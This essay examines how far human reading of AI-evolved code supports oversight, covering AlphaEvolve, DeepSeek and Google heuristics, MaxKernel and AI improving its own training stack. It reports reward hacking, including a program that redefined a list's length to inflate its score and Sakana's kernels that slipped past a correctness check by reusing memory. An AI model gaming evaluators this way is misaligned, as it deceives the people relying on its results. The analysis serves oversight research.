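The original program, published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, sorts the experts by load and gives each one to the least busy processor with a free slot. The evolved program also starts from a sorted list, but it then assigns the experts to processors in a fixed zigzag order, reversing direction after each round, without using the loads again.

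Suppose six experts have loads of 10, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and two processors have three slots each.

| Method | Processor A | Processor B | Busiest processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy first | 10 + 1 + 1 | 4 + 4 + 4 | 12 |
| Zigzag | 10 + 4 + 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 | 15 |

The zigzag gives the busiest processor 25% more work, but in tests by Cheng and colleagues, the two methods balanced the load equally well. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, compared with about 540 for DeepSeek's. The system also makes extra copies of busy experts before placing them, so a single dominant load should be uncommon, but an engineer who had read the code would know to test for one.

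Reading the code this way should also work well for Borg, because the scheduling function is short enough for an engineer to construct difficult cases by hand. She still needs the simulator to find out how often those cases occur and how serious they are.

Cheng and colleagues used tests, rather than relying on reading the code, to detect *overfitting*, in which a program suits its test cases but does badly on others. For the spot-machine problem, they gave the search only 30% of the workload records and measured the final program on the full set. They also list overfitting and reward hacking among the common failures of evolved programs, though they had a language model judge 420 records to estimate how often each failure occurs. In a follow-up paper, they recommend more varied tests and limits on what the search may edit.

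### A questionable comparison in a caching rule

A cache keeps data that programs may need again soon, and it has to discard something when it is full. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used a language model to evolve functions that score each stored item so the cache can discard the lowest-scoring one. They print one function of about 20 lines, which they interpret as favoring small and frequently used items and penalizing large or old ones.

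One of the lines they cite as a penalty for old items looks wrong. It subtracts 30 points if the time of an item's last use is less than the 75th percentile of ages in the cache, which compares a clock reading with a length of time. Suppose the clock reads 1,000,000 and the 75th percentile of ages is 50,000. An item last used at 500,000 is far older than most, but it gets no penalty because 500,000 is greater than 50,000. As the clock advances, the penalty applies only to items last used near the start of the record.

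This reading assumes that the input called `ages` contains ages, as its name and the authors' list of inputs suggest. If so, the function did well despite the mistake, perhaps because another line already subtracts points for age. A candidate without the mistake might have scored no better, in which case the search would not have favored it.

Reading the function would also not have shown how widely it would work. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved four functions, each on a single record of storage requests, and then ran them on all 105 records in the collection. The printed function beat all 14 standard methods on 48% of the records, while another beat them on only 14%. The researchers conclude from these runs, not from the code, that the functions don't overfit to a single record.

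They also tried evolving code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where an automatic verifier must approve each program. It approved 63 of 100 candidates on the first attempt. Missing protection against division by zero was among the most common reasons for rejection. A reader can find the same kind of gap in Google's scheduling function, but the verifier finds it in any program that has it, without anyone having to look.

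Dwivedula and colleagues present evolved code as more interpretable than a neural network, but they don't test that claim with readers. They leave open how engineers would debug and validate such code.

### A "hallucination loss" that misses its target

The white paper by Novikov and colleagues gives a longer example from AlphaEvolve itself, printing the changes it made to a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice. AlphaEvolve evolved a program of this kind that found a way to do it in 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

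The program searches for a multiplication method by adjusting three arrays of numbers called *factors*. The factors are combined in a fixed way to produce a larger table. If this table exactly matches a known target, the factors describe a correct method. At each step, the program calculates a *loss*, which measures how far the factors are from a good answer, and changes the factors to reduce it.

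In the evolved program, the loss has three parts. The reconstruction term measures the distance from the target. The discretization term pushes the factors toward whole and half numbers, and the third term penalizes large values. The code calculates them in this order:

1. It combines the factors into a table and stores the result as `rec_tensor`.
2. It adds a little random noise to the target.
3. With a certain probability, it replaces the factors with random numbers.
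4. It compares `rec_tensor` with the noisy target to get the reconstruction term.
5. It calculates the other two terms from the factors.

A comment above the third step describes it as a "Hallucination loss" that "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". The step can't affect the reconstruction term, because the program has already calculated `rec_tensor` by then. A reader relying on the comment would expect the random numbers to change the reconstruction, forcing the search to try something new.

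The step can still affect the other two terms, though not in the way the comment describes. The program decides at random whether to replace values, using a function from JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. The function returns a single yes or no unless the programmer requests an array of answers or supplies an array of probabilities. The code doesn't request an array of answers, and the probability appears to be a single number, so each factor changes completely or not at all. The program also uses the same random key for all three factors, so they all get the same answer.

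When the answer is yes, the discretization and large-value terms are computed from random numbers instead of the real factors, so they don't affect how the program adjusts the factors. The step effectively switches off two of the three terms for some updates, at most about a fifth of them given the listed probabilities. A separate setting controls the size of the random numbers, but it changes only the reported loss, not the adjustments.

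This may even help, because a program that sometimes stops pushing the factors toward whole numbers might escape from a poor solution. An engineer would have to remove the step and rerun the search to find out. Several other comments in the printed changes do not match the code.

| Comment | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Add "gradient noise" | Adds noise to the factors after the program has used the gradient, the calculated direction of improvement, to update them |
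| "Increase scale slightly" for the starting values | Multiplies the scale by 0.2 |
| Vary the weight of the "half-integer loss" over time | Varies the weight of the whole discretization term, including the part for whole numbers |

These mismatches survived because the search did not select against them. Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number, and comments affect neither. A useless step could also remain without doing harm, since the range for the replacement probability includes zero, which turns the step off.

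None of this casts doubt on the 48 multiplications. The evaluator rounded the factors to whole or half numbers before testing them, to avoid numerical error, and anyone can check the resulting method by ordinary algebra. The example shows that a careful reader can catch a mistake that thousands of automatic evaluations left in place, but also that comments can make evolved code look easier to understand than it is. An engineer who trusted this comment would think they understood the program when they didn't.

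### How length limits reading

The hallucination step is hard to notice because its parts are far apart. The code calculates `rec_tensor` about 20 lines above the replacement and starts using the changed factors more than 20 lines below it. In the printed changes, the section around the loss function grew from 13 lines to 86. The number of adjustable settings rose from 2 to 13, which makes 78 pairs that might affect each other. By comparison, Borg's scheduling function has seven lines and no settings.

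FunSearch's programs were short enough for a reader to trace every variable, but AlphaEvolve is stronger partly because it can change more code. When Novikov and colleagues let it change only the loss function in the matrix-multiplication search, it did worse than when it could change the whole file. A user who restricts AlphaEvolve to a short block to keep the result readable may therefore get a weaker program.

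*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study of expert users, suggests that people mostly stop reading programs when they get long. The study followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A single experiment could run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long.

The mathematicians judged progress mainly from the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs produced, and pictures of those objects. The researchers concluded that reviewing a program of more than 1,000 lines was an inefficient way to diagnose an experiment. The software also offered short summaries written by a language model, which were vague but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely. Some users let experiments run longer, hoping for a simpler solution.

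This evidence transfers only partly to Google's infrastructure. Some of the mathematicians rarely wrote code, while Borg's engineers work with it every day. A mathematician can also check a finished object without understanding the program that made it. For example, if a program arranges 593 spheres around a central one, she can measure the distances between them to check that none overlap. A scheduling rule doesn't produce an object that can be checked this way, so an engineer has more reason to read it. The study used interviews, messages and usage records, and it didn't measure how many faults anyone found by reading.

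The mathematicians often ran into reward hacking. One user said that apparent success in an experiment often came from cheating. Another reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If an evaluator uses a list's length to count its points, such a program could return ten points and have them counted as a thousand. Anyone who opened the code and saw a list with its own definition of length would be suspicious, but someone has to open the code first.

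Google DeepMind's researchers responded by adding a language model that looks for known loopholes before an experiment starts. Users found it helpful, but new reward hacks still appeared during the search.

### Outsiders and the AI CUDA Engineer

Reward hacking became a public problem for the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. The company had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and evolve kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors, and claimed that the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Sakana had published the kernels, so outsiders could examine them. Within days, users on X reported that some of the speedups were not real. One ran a kernel and found it was about three times slower than the standard code.

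Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat. In some cases, a flaw in how the evaluation handled memory let kernels avoid the correctness check. This can happen if a test runs trusted code first and leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel given the same memory for its output can then pass by returning what is already there, and it seems very fast because it does almost no work. Sakana strengthened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

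The case is stronger evidence for publishing code than for reading it. Outsiders needed the kernels to check the claims, but they only had to run a kernel to see that it was slow, and they could have timed a neural network just as easily. Reading the code helped explain the false result, but the explanation involved the evaluator as well as the kernel, so an engineer who reviews only the evolved program could miss such a flaw. Google hasn't published its tiling heuristic, so outsiders can't examine it this way.

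### People can follow a model and miss its mistakes

The strongest experimental evidence against Google's assumption comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Across its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were the same either way.

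Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do. But participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them and distracted them from what was odd about the apartment.

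Borg's engineers should be better placed to find faults than these participants were. They know the system, can run the code on any case they like, and may spend days on a fault once they know it exists. The participants had only a few numbers on a screen and no particular reason to expect a mistake. But a reviewer approving a routine change to evolved code is in a similar position to the participants, especially if the comments are clear and the tests have passed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* also cites research in which programmers found checking AI-written code demanding, so a reviewer under pressure may settle for a quick look.

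The apartment experiments show that predicting a model and noticing its mistakes are separate skills, so a test of how well engineers predict the scheduling rule could not replace a test of whether they find planted faults. The experiments don't show that readable code would make Borg's engineers worse at finding faults.

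## What does readable code show when AI improves its own training stack?

If an engineer misses a fault in Borg's scheduling rule, Google may waste some computing capacity, but a fault in the code that trains Gemini could affect the next version of Gemini, which may then write more of that code. Gemini has already helped write parts of its own *training stack*, meaning the chips, kernels, compilers, schedulers and training code that Google uses to produce it. How much an engineer can learn from reading such code depends on the part of the stack it belongs to.

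### From one Gemini to the next

In the loop the white paper describes, Gemini 2.0 models proposed the tiling heuristic that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Newer Gemini models now power AlphaEvolve, so they can propose the next round of changes.

A stronger Gemini should also make AlphaEvolve stronger. When Novikov and colleagues replaced their mix of models with a single small one, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices. But the tiling heuristic shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which by itself would leave the model about as capable as before. Gemini would improve only if Google used the saved computing time for more training or more experiments.

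People also do much of the work between one Gemini model and the next. They choose the kernel, write the evaluator, decide whether to use the result and plan the next model's training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, counts such combinations of human and AI work as possible cases of *recursive improvement*, because the term doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. The improvements from one cycle must still add to the capacity for further improvement, and a larger role for AI or a better version of one component isn't enough to show that they do.

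### How much can one kernel save?

Google's 23% kernel speedup and 1% cut in training time imply that the kernel took up about 4 or 5% of that time. In a training run that would have lasted 1,000 hours, the heuristic saves 10. If "23% speedup" means 23% less time, the kernel must have taken about 43 hours before the change, because 23% of 43 is about 10. If it means 23% more work in the same time, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7%, so it must have taken about 53 hours.

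| | 23% less time | 23% more work in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel's share of training time before | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Kernel's share afterwards | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Saving from a second speedup of the same size | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Saving if the kernel took no time at all | 3.4% | 4.4% |

The last row shows the most this kernel can still contribute, however good the next heuristic is. The shares are rough because Google may have rounded the 1% from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the kernel could have taken anywhere from about 2% to 8% of training time.

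The real limit is lower, because no kernel can run faster than the chip allows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast. It also describes a second limit, which applies when AI speeds up only one part of a process. The rest then takes up a growing share of the total time, so further gains in the first part matter less. In Gemini's case, the rest was about 95% of training.

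Their paper also gives a way to estimate how much capability the 1% saving could have added. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that 1% more training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point. So if Google had used the whole saving for more training, Gemini would have gained about a fifteenth of that difference.

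The 1% saving also looks small next to the general pace of research. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, researchers achieve a 1% saving in about three days. This comparison leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saved, which could matter more than the 1% if the engineers used it to improve other parts of the stack.

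### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. They also suggested a more direct loop, in which Google would train the next Gemini to produce on its own the kind of results that AlphaEvolve finds by searching. This training would change what Gemini learns, which the tiling heuristic does not, and they expected it to improve the next AlphaEvolve too.

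Google DeepMind's May 2026 impact report describes wider use of AlphaEvolve. The system found better cache rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The report also credits it with advances in neural network building blocks, synthetic data generation and safety measures for advanced AI models, but doesn't say whether Google used any of these to train Gemini. It gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or the length of the loop, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains are still moderate.

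Google has also built a system that writes whole kernels instead of only choosing their block sizes. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a group of AI agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that plan, write, test and tune a TPU kernel and measure its speed. They tested the system on the 50 tasks of *JAXBench* (2026), a public benchmark. Seventeen of the tasks come from the published designs of models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

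When Gemini wrote 100 versions of each kernel without feedback from the compiler and the tests, it produced a correct one for only 10 of the 50 tasks. With that feedback, and five parallel attempts at each task, it produced a correct kernel for all 50. The best ones ran 1.62 times as fast on average as code from Google's standard compiler.

Experts had already written kernels for eight of the tasks. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report that MaxKernel's kernels for these eight ran 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, and the experts' kernels 2.02 times as fast. Their detailed results give 2.69 and 2.43 instead. MaxKernel's lead over the experts was therefore only 11% to 15%, and it varied a lot by task. MaxKernel achieved a speedup of 6.74 on one form of attention, compared with the experts' 2.41, but only 1.42 on a related form, where the experts achieved 4.65.

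These are benchmark results, and Wang and colleagues don't report that Google trains Gemini with any of the kernels. The results do show that Gemini can now write code at a level of the stack where AlphaEvolve was choosing three block sizes in 2025.

### Edits that preserve the computation and edits that change the model

The tiling heuristic and the circuit simplification were both meant to leave the results of the computation unchanged. Suppose a kernel multiplies the row 1, 2, 3, 4 by the column 5, 6, 7, 8. It multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the products, 5 + 12 + 21 + 32, to get 70. A new tiling heuristic might split the work in half, so that the kernel adds the first two products to get 17 and the last two to get 53, then adds those sums to get 70 again. If a reviewer confirms that the kernel handles every split correctly, they know that the edit can't change what Gemini learns,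 apart from the effects of rounding.

Other edits are meant to change what a model learns. In an illustration of how AlphaEvolve works, Novikov and colleagues show a language model editing the training code of an image-recognition network. The model increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six. It also replaces the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, with a version that adds *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The reason given is that the new optimizer "is generally a better choice", which justifies trying it but doesn't predict its effect on this network.

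Such an edit can matter a lot even in a tiny model. Suppose the model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. In the training data, both inputs and the right answer are always 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If the weights start at 1 and 0, the old optimizer leaves them there. With weight decay, they drift toward 0.5 and 0.5. Both versions do almost equally well on the training data, but if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the old version predicts 1 and the new one predicts about 0.5.

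A reviewer can work out from an optimizer's code what a model with two weights will learn from one training example. When a model has billions of weights and trains on trillions of words, she can read every line of the optimizer, understand exactly how it changes each weight, and still not know how the finished model will answer a question. To find out, she has to test the model, and tests cover only the questions somebody thought to ask.

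| Edit | What the code can tell a reviewer | What it can't tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Block sizes | The kernel does the same multiplication in different pieces | Whether differences in rounding matter |
| Circuit simplification | The circuit gives the same output for every input, if she also has a proof | How much power the finished chip will use |
| Number format | Where the program rounds, and by how much | Whether the errors build up during training |
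| Optimizer or loss | How the program calculates each update | What the model has learned after many updates |
| Architecture | Which calculations the network can combine | What the network will use them for |
| Synthetic data | How the program generates each example | Which habits the model will pick up from them |

AlphaEvolve has made edits of the second kind in real work, including the same change of optimizer in the program that searched for faster matrix multiplication. Nobody needed to predict the effect of that change, because anyone could check the resulting method by algebra. A language model's behavior can't be checked that way. Google DeepMind also reports that Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. If the quality changed, at least some of the edits probably affected what the model learned.

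### Rounding blurs the line

Because of rounding, an edit that leaves the mathematics unchanged may still change the results slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a kernel as correct if its output was close enough to the reference. For most tasks, they allowed an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the right answer, so if the right answer was 1, an output between 0.98 and 1.02 would pass. For three tasks, including two common parts of language models, they allowed 0.1 plus 10%. If the right answer was 0.05, an output of −0.05 would pass, even though it has the wrong sign.

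They chose the looser limits to allow for the normal rounding of a 16-bit number format, and they don't report errors that large. Small errors are also usually harmless because training already involves a lot of randomness, but they can affect what a model learns. For example, some language models send each word to whichever of several subnetworks has the highest score. If two scores are 0.501 and 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and a different subnetwork then learns from that word.

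Rounding does more damage when the errors all go the same way. Suppose a weight is 1 and training adds 0.001 to it a thousand times, which should bring it to 2. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the computer rounds 1.001 down to 1 every time and the weight never changes. Engineers normally avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. If an edit removed that copy to save memory, parts of the model would stop learning, but the edit would look like a harmless speedup because a test of one step would show an error of only 0.1%, well within the limits above.

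### What code gives the people in charge

Code still has advantages for oversight, whoever wrote it. As with Borg's scheduling rule, a reviewer can see which lines changed. The version history shows when each change went in, so if a training run goes wrong, engineers can identify which changes might have caused it. They can also rerun the tests after every change and have outside experts inspect the same files.

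MaxKernel has several of these features. It records the code, test results and speed of every successful version, and returns to the fastest valid one at the end. It also has a mode in which the agents stop after each stage so an engineer can read and correct the plan or draft. Wang and colleagues recommend this mode for complex kernels, where expert judgment is most useful.

One of MaxKernel's repairs shows how reading code can help. An attention kernel crashed on inputs with padding at the start because the padding led it to calculate a negative size for a block of data. MaxKernel added instructions that stop the size from going below the allowed minimum. A reviewer can understand this change quickly and ask whether the negative size was a symptom of a mistake elsewhere, which a test that only checks for crashes wouldn't reveal.

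Rollback is less useful for training code than for a scheduler. Borg stops using a bad scheduling rule for the next job once engineers remove it, but removing a bad change to the optimizer doesn't change models already trained with it, because the effects are in their weights. Engineers would have to retrain those models, which can be very expensive, or try to correct them with further training.

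### More changes than people can read

All of these advantages except the tests depend on somebody reading the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies how code reading changed at a company that makes customer support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before it goes in.

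The company reached its goal after ten months. By April 2026, it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
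| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number merged without human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People commented on about 65, up from 39, but the number without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

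Quality didn't obviously suffer. Engineers reversed about the same share of changes as before. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. To He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures miss many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code. The measures would be even less informative for training code, where a bad change might make the model slightly worse without causing a crash or giving anyone a reason to reverse it.

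The company isn't typical, since it gave engineers unlimited access to AI tools and set a public target. A laboratory might also review training code much more carefully than code for a customer-support product. Still, it would face the same shortage if AI tripled the number of changes while the number of qualified reviewers grew by half.

AI reviewers can fill the gap, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them. If the same model writes a change and reviews it, it may overlook the same problem twice. MaxKernel's tests have a similar weakness. An agent writes them before the work starts, and the system then freezes them so that later agents can't weaken them to get a bad kernel through, but this also means that later agents can't add anything the first agent left out.

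Reviewers also usually look at changes one at a time, and changes that are harmless separately can cause problems together. Suppose data passes through 50 kernels in a row, and each makes its results 0.5% too large. Each kernel would pass a test that allows 1% error, but the final result would be 28% too large. Most networks rescale their results along the way, which would correct much of this particular error, but a reviewer who saw only one of the 50 changes would have no reason to check their combined effect.

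### What should a person have to understand?

A developer can test a new model for dangerous capabilities without knowing what changed in the code that trained it. Such a test may show that the model is safe to release, but not that anyone understands how the training stack is changing. A rule that requires human understanding would have to specify which changes a person must read and what she must be able to explain about them.

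He and colleagues recommend that companies start by setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go in without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. In a training stack, whether a change needs human review could depend on the kind of edit. Software could approve new block sizes if the kernel has passed strict tests for every size the heuristic can return. A new optimizer would need a person's approval, followed by tests of the trained model. Changes to number formats would need the same approval and tests, even if their author presents them as speedups.

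*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that anyone claiming AI is improving itself should specify how much people are involved and where. Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve do this only in part. The white paper, for example, doesn't say whether anyone read the tiling heuristic before Google used it to train Gemini.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or computing power, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

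They estimate that AI research could sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch index made researchers at least 15% more productive. They base the current figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was unclear, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%.

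A single improvement illustrates the difference between 9% and 15%. Suppose a 1% rise in research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Models then gain 0.065 points, which at 9% per point raises research effort by another 0.6%. The next round adds about 0.3%, and later rounds add less and less, bringing the total to about 2.4%. At 15% per point, each round would be about as large as the one before, so the gains would keep accumulating.

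Both numbers are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the current value to be higher because newer models are more useful in research.

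The threshold could also be wrong. It is based on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which covers only the first stage of training. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate of ten times a year for the whole process. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the choice of estimates.

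Other evidence from the laboratories shows that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much this speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The first and last of these figures measure only code output and compute use. The comparison of decisions does test research judgment, but Anthropic ran it on its own model.

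Forecasters disagree as well. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling that growth rate.

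The main arguments against a self-sustaining loop are that researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, that progress may depend on new data, and that AI may soon use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with architectures, where researchers must train a model to find out whether an idea works. They therefore think progress could come in spurts that fade as the easy parts approach their limits.

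The edits that are easiest to check are mostly the ones that preserve the computation. Engineers can oversee these fairly well with tests and proofs, but the possible gains are limited, since a kernel that already runs at half the chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed. A self-improvement loop that kept accelerating would need larger gains from changes to optimizers, architectures and data, where reading the code reveals least about the resulting model. By definition, it would also do so without more people, so each reviewer would have more and more of these changes to check.
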